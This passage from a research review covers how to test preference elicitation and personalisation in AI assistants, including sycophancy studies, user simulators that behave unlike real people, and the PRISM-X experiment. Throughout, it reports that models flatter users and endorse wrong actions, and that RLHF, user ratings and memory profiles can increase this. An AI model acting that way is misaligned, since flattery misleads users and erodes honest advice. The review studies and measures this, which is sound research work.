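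A reward model fitted to people's choices doesn't always favour the replies that those choices favour on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with two groups of replies in which people's choices favour the first group on average, measured by log odds, but the best-fitting logistic reward model scores the second group higher. The choices don't fit the logistic formula, so this is another case of a mistaken response model.

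*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models told posters they were not in the wrong in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided they were.

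In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one designed not to be. Those with the sycophantic assistant later rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who judged the two assistants by user ratings would pick the sycophantic one.

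A more recent study suggests that ordinary assistants do less damage than this implies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. The gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions was still 0.22 SD smaller among those who used the AI than among those who had no AI. It would have been larger if people had simply absorbed the advice. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would widen the gap.

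Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful information from the AI and discounted its flattery, at least when it flattered them no more than they were used to. When the researchers made the AI much more sycophantic, the two groups converged less, but still didn't move further apart than people without an AI.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with none. An ordinary assistant could be better than no advice and worse than frank advice. The studies also used different tasks, and people probably find it harder to discount praise about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment decision.

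Findings on users' reactions are more consistent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people discuss policy or get feedback on emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy made people find the AI less useful and less enjoyable.

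Together, these results suggest that approval is highest around the amount of sycophancy that assistants already have. If so, developers who follow user ratings have little reason to increase or reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time, which is consistent with this.

Sycophancy is difficult to measure, which makes it harder to reduce. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two established tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the other measures whether a model validates people and their actions. *SyPS* (2026) adds that tests with neutral wording may underestimate the problem, because real users often sound confident or upset, or show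 that they want reassurance.

Giving an assistant a profile of the user can make it more sycophantic. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting users' factual errors when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 with any of the four memory systems. An assistant can reduce the risk by using the profile only for matters on which the user is the authority. The physiotherapist with the sore back can decide how technical the explanation should be, but their preferences don't affect whether a treatment works.

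## Testing whether elicitation works

People often give good ratings to an assistant that flatters them, so high ratings don't show that its questions helped. Every other measure is incomplete too, so a convincing test needs several measures and a baseline.

### What to measure

The most direct test compares the system's estimate of a user's preferences with the true ones. The true preferences are known only in simulations, so studies with people usually check how well the system predicts answers it hasn't seen. A system can score well without learning anything about the user. If a profile covers 15 criteria and the user cares about only three, a system that puts "no preference" for everything is right about 12 of them, or 80%.

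Ranking measures such as NDCG, which the MovieLens simulations used, count only the preferences that affect the order of the items. But NDCG compares a list with the best possible ordering of the same items, so a list of bad films can get a perfect score.

The usual measure for an assistant is alignment, which is how well its final reply meets the user's preferences according to a judge. This score depends on both how well the assistant asks questions and how well it writes. Bose and colleagues used the same model to write the replies for every method, so that any difference came from the profiles. In Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues separate the two skills by taking a model's loss when it has to ask and subtracting its loss when it has every fact. They use the model's first plan, because a rejection would reveal that something is wrong even if the model had asked nothing useful.

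Time, drop-out rates and a short survey measure effort better than the number of questions does. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people rated four elicitation methods on mental effort, whether they could fully express their preferences, and whether they trusted the result. Those ratings need to be reported separately, since people can trust a poor result.

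The best evidence that people like the result is a blind choice, in which they don't know which system produced which reply. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 30 choices between two replies. Without their knowing, the system learned from the first 15 choices and was tested on the last 15. In the test choices, they picked the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 test choices were independent, presumably because one person's choices resemble each other. Recruiting more people would therefore narrow it more than asking each person for more choices.

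In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people chose the personalised reply over a generic one in 62% of pairs. This result doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the individual from the benefit of using a style that most people like.

### Satisfied users can miss mistakes

Being asked questions can make people less careful with the answer they receive. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, one reply met the user's wish to install the lock themselves but allowed two weeks for delivery, when the task required installation within one week.

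| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones, so people became more willing to accept any reply but barely better at telling correct replies from faulty ones. They were more likely to miss mistakes on a topic the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those replies compared with 43% when the mistake was on another topic.

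The replies were also based on people's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting reply. A developer who recorded only satisfaction and acceptance would have counted many of the faulty replies as successes.

### What to compare it with

Any test needs four baselines, with the same model writing the replies in each case:

- **No questions.** PrefDisco showed that asking can make replies worse, so a system has to beat silence first.
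- **Random questions.** These show whether the choice of questions matters, which it did only slightly in CAPE's tests.
- **A form.** The user ticks boxes or writes a paragraph. If this works as well, the conversation is unnecessary.
- **The average person's preferences.** This baseline asks nothing, yet it came close to CAPE's score.

The average is hard to beat partly because it already suits most people, but Bose and colleagues point out that it fails users with unusual preferences. If 90% of users want plain language, asking about it can help only the other 10%, and a gain of 30 points for each of them raises the overall score by 3. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for users with unusual preferences.

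A test of elicitation needs an upper limit on prediction accuracy, because people contradict themselves and even a perfect model of the user can't predict every answer. Researchers can estimate that limit by repeating some questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 1,047 judgments of pairs of replies, 75 of which were repeats to check consistency.

### How simulated users are built

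Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most of the results on AI assistants in earlier sections came from simulated users. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built simulated users for a clothes-shopping assistant in three common ways. One simulator was prompted with the shopper's goal and a description of how real shoppers behave. Another also had the three most similar real conversations added to its prompt at each turn. The third was a Gemini model trained on real shoppers' messages.

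Simulated users tend to make a system look better than it would with real people. Their preferences are written in the prompt, whereas real people don't always know what they want. Simulated users also usually answer in full, and they show no fatigue unless a designer programs it in.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same agent performed with 451 people and 31 user simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also gave too much information at once. When GPT-5.1 judged the agent, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale,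 but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

These participants played a customer described in written instructions, so they knew what they wanted. The gap could be larger for people who are still deciding.

Simulators can also make a system look worse. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulator completed 92.8% of its tasks when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, and 62.8% when the assistant reported only success or failure. With the shorter replies, the simulator lost track of what it had already tried. A developer could mistake the difference for evidence that people prefer wordy assistants.

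Errors can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping-service tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American participants, the average was close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of the gap between simulated and real scores is chance, because each task's simulated score came from only five runs, and repeating them would have moved the extreme scores towards the middle.

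The differences between groups of users are much less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a developer who relied on it would overlook the people the agent served worst.

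### Making simulated users more realistic

Tang and colleagues found that people playing the staff member in Ask2Decide left out the correcting fact in 43% of replies after a wrong plan, compared with only 7% for an ordinary simulator. These people had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, so ignorance doesn't explain their omissions.

The researchers used their 79 sessions with people to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

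1. A program decides at random whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, and how long the reply should be, using rates measured from the participants.
2. A language model picks out the facts that the assistant's message asked about.
3. The model writes the reply at the chosen length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. Across 11 measures of how people answer, its average distance from real people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the ordinary simulator. The comparison included the people whose replies had set the rates, so it probably overstates how well CalOp would match new people. Matching the overall rate also doesn't show that CalOp leaves out facts in the same situations as people.

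More realistic replies made little clear difference to the final plans. The plans' average loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the ordinary simulator, and the margins of error overlap. With the ordinary simulator, 48.5% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% with people, so the simulator made plans look worse in some cases and better in others.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses this kind of prompt, describing a "lazy, passive" user who may correct the assistant's mistakes but doesn't have to. Such prompts need to be checked against real conversations before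 anyone relies on them.

Meshi and colleagues ran a good test of user simulators. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. They then gave simulators only the conversations with the helpful assistant and tested them on the bad one. The two kinds of simulator built from real conversations showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The third kind, which had only a prompt, adapted less realistically. A trained classifier could still tell all three from people with 99% accuracy, and one that only counted words and word pairs reached 92%.

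The same shoppers also reported how satisfied they had been at each turn, so outside estimates of their satisfaction could be checked against their reports. A language model's estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.17 with those reports. Human raters who read the conversations did no better, at about 0.16, yet the model and the raters agreed with each other at 0.58. Agreement with human annotators is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether the user was satisfied.

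Even users can miss mistakes when they judge an answer themselves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compared simulated and human verdicts on whether an answer was satisfactory and found that the two agreed in 72 of 89 cases. In six of the 17 disagreements, the person accepted an answer that looked right but conflicted with the requirement the simulator had been given.

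A designer should also check how much a simulated user reveals without being asked. M R and colleagues audited 667 answers that a simulated user gave to their trained image assistant. The simulated user had volunteered only 1% of the missing details in those answers, so the assistant had obtained nearly all of them by asking. A similar audit would have caught the simulated user that accepted a questioner's invented statements.

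Another approach is to imitate particular people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one annotator's past judgments, explanations and on-screen behaviour, and has it predict that annotator's next choices. This is closer to what personalisation needs, because a simulator can match the average person and still be wrong about every individual.

### PRISM-X

The largest test of personalisation with the people it was meant for appeared in May 2026. In 2023, the PRISM project had collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries, about 46 ratings each. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to compare four models:

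- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together.
- **Individual:** the same training, plus a short learned code for each person that the model reads before every request.
- **Prompted:** an untrained Llama model whose prompt described the person. The description covered either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of the person's preferences written by GPT-4o.

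Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent one message to all four models and chose the best reply, without knowing which model was which. They then talked to every model for at least two minutes in total before ranking and rating them. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they were not charged.

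| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating compared with base (out of 100) | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model produced three quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. Using about 46 of each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points out of 100. That difference was statistically significant, but the corresponding differences in first choices, final rankings and price were not.

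Length explains much of the rest. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.57. The two trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. At that rate, length alone would raise the trained models' odds by about 25% over the base model and lower the prompted model's by about 18%. The odds actually rose 46% for the individual model and 31% for the pooled model, and fell 20% for the prompted one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the base model.

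Training also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings for both. After adjusting for length and other traits, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the increase in sycophancy may account for about one point of the trained models' gain, nearly as much as the gain from information about the individual.

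Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so their poor result for prompting is weak evidence about today's leading assistants. Descriptions containing only demographics produced an average rating of 52, and adding the preference summary raised it to 59, about level with the base model. Guessing people's preferences from their age and job seems to have been worse than not personalising.

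The experiment tested old ratings rather than new questions, mostly in open conversation. Personal data might help more where people differ sharply, as when a physiotherapist and a patient both ask about back pain. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation for the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still described them.

They also found methods based on stated preferences or ratings more acceptable, scoring them 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

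#### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

Both versions reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost exactly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, but a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. A developer relying on that version would have concluded that individual training was useless or harmful.

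The simulators were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% after holding conversations themselves, where guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings matched their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time. The simulators' improvement over guessing was therefore about a third as large as that of people's own ratings in the first case and a sixth as large in the second.

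The order in which models were shown strongly affected the simulator's choices. When it held its own conversations, the simulator ranked the first model shown as best 44.9% of the time and the last model shown as best 7.2% of the time. People chose the first 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias mostly added noise, but in a study with a fixed order it could have decided the winner.

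The conversations also differed. Simulated users favoured well-worn debates such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users flattered the models far more than people did (3.4 against 1.2 out of 10). In real conversations, sycophancy from either side led to slightly more from the other at the next turn, whereas in simulated ones the model became less sycophantic when the user became more so. A simulated test could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up with real users.

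Models newer than GPT-4o may imitate people better, although Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better simulators. For now, simulated users are useful for discarding designs that fail badly, but they can't show whether a system has understood a particular person, which is the purpose of personalisation.

### A testing protocol

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then checking a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The following order puts the cheapest reasons to stop first:

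1. **Check that people answer consistently.** Ask some of them the same questions twice, a week or more apart. *Sign of failure:* the two sets of answers agree little more than chance would predict, so the questions need changing.
2. **Check that the information is useful.** Let people compare a generic reply with one written from everything known about them. *Sign of failure:* they don't prefer the informed reply, so better questions can't help.
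3. **Run the four baselines.** Allow the same number of answers wherever the system asks questions, and report unusual users separately. *Sign of failure:* the system does no better than the average person's preferences.
4. **Vary the simulated user.** Use several models, and include users who give short answers, withhold corrections, change their minds or leave. Audit what they give away. *Sign of failure:* the winning system changes with the simulator.
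5. **Run a blind test with new people on their own tasks.** Randomise the order and compare replies of similar length. Detecting a true preference of 55% four times out of five takes about 780 independent choices, while 67% takes about 65. *Sign of failure:* people choose the system's replies no more often than those based on average preferences.
6. **Plant some mistakes.** *Sign of failure:* people who answered questions accept more faulty replies than people who didn't.
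7. **Measure the cost and follow up.** Record time, effort and drop-outs, then ask again some weeks later whether the result was useful. *Sign of failure:* people liked the reply at first but wouldn't answer the questions again to get it.
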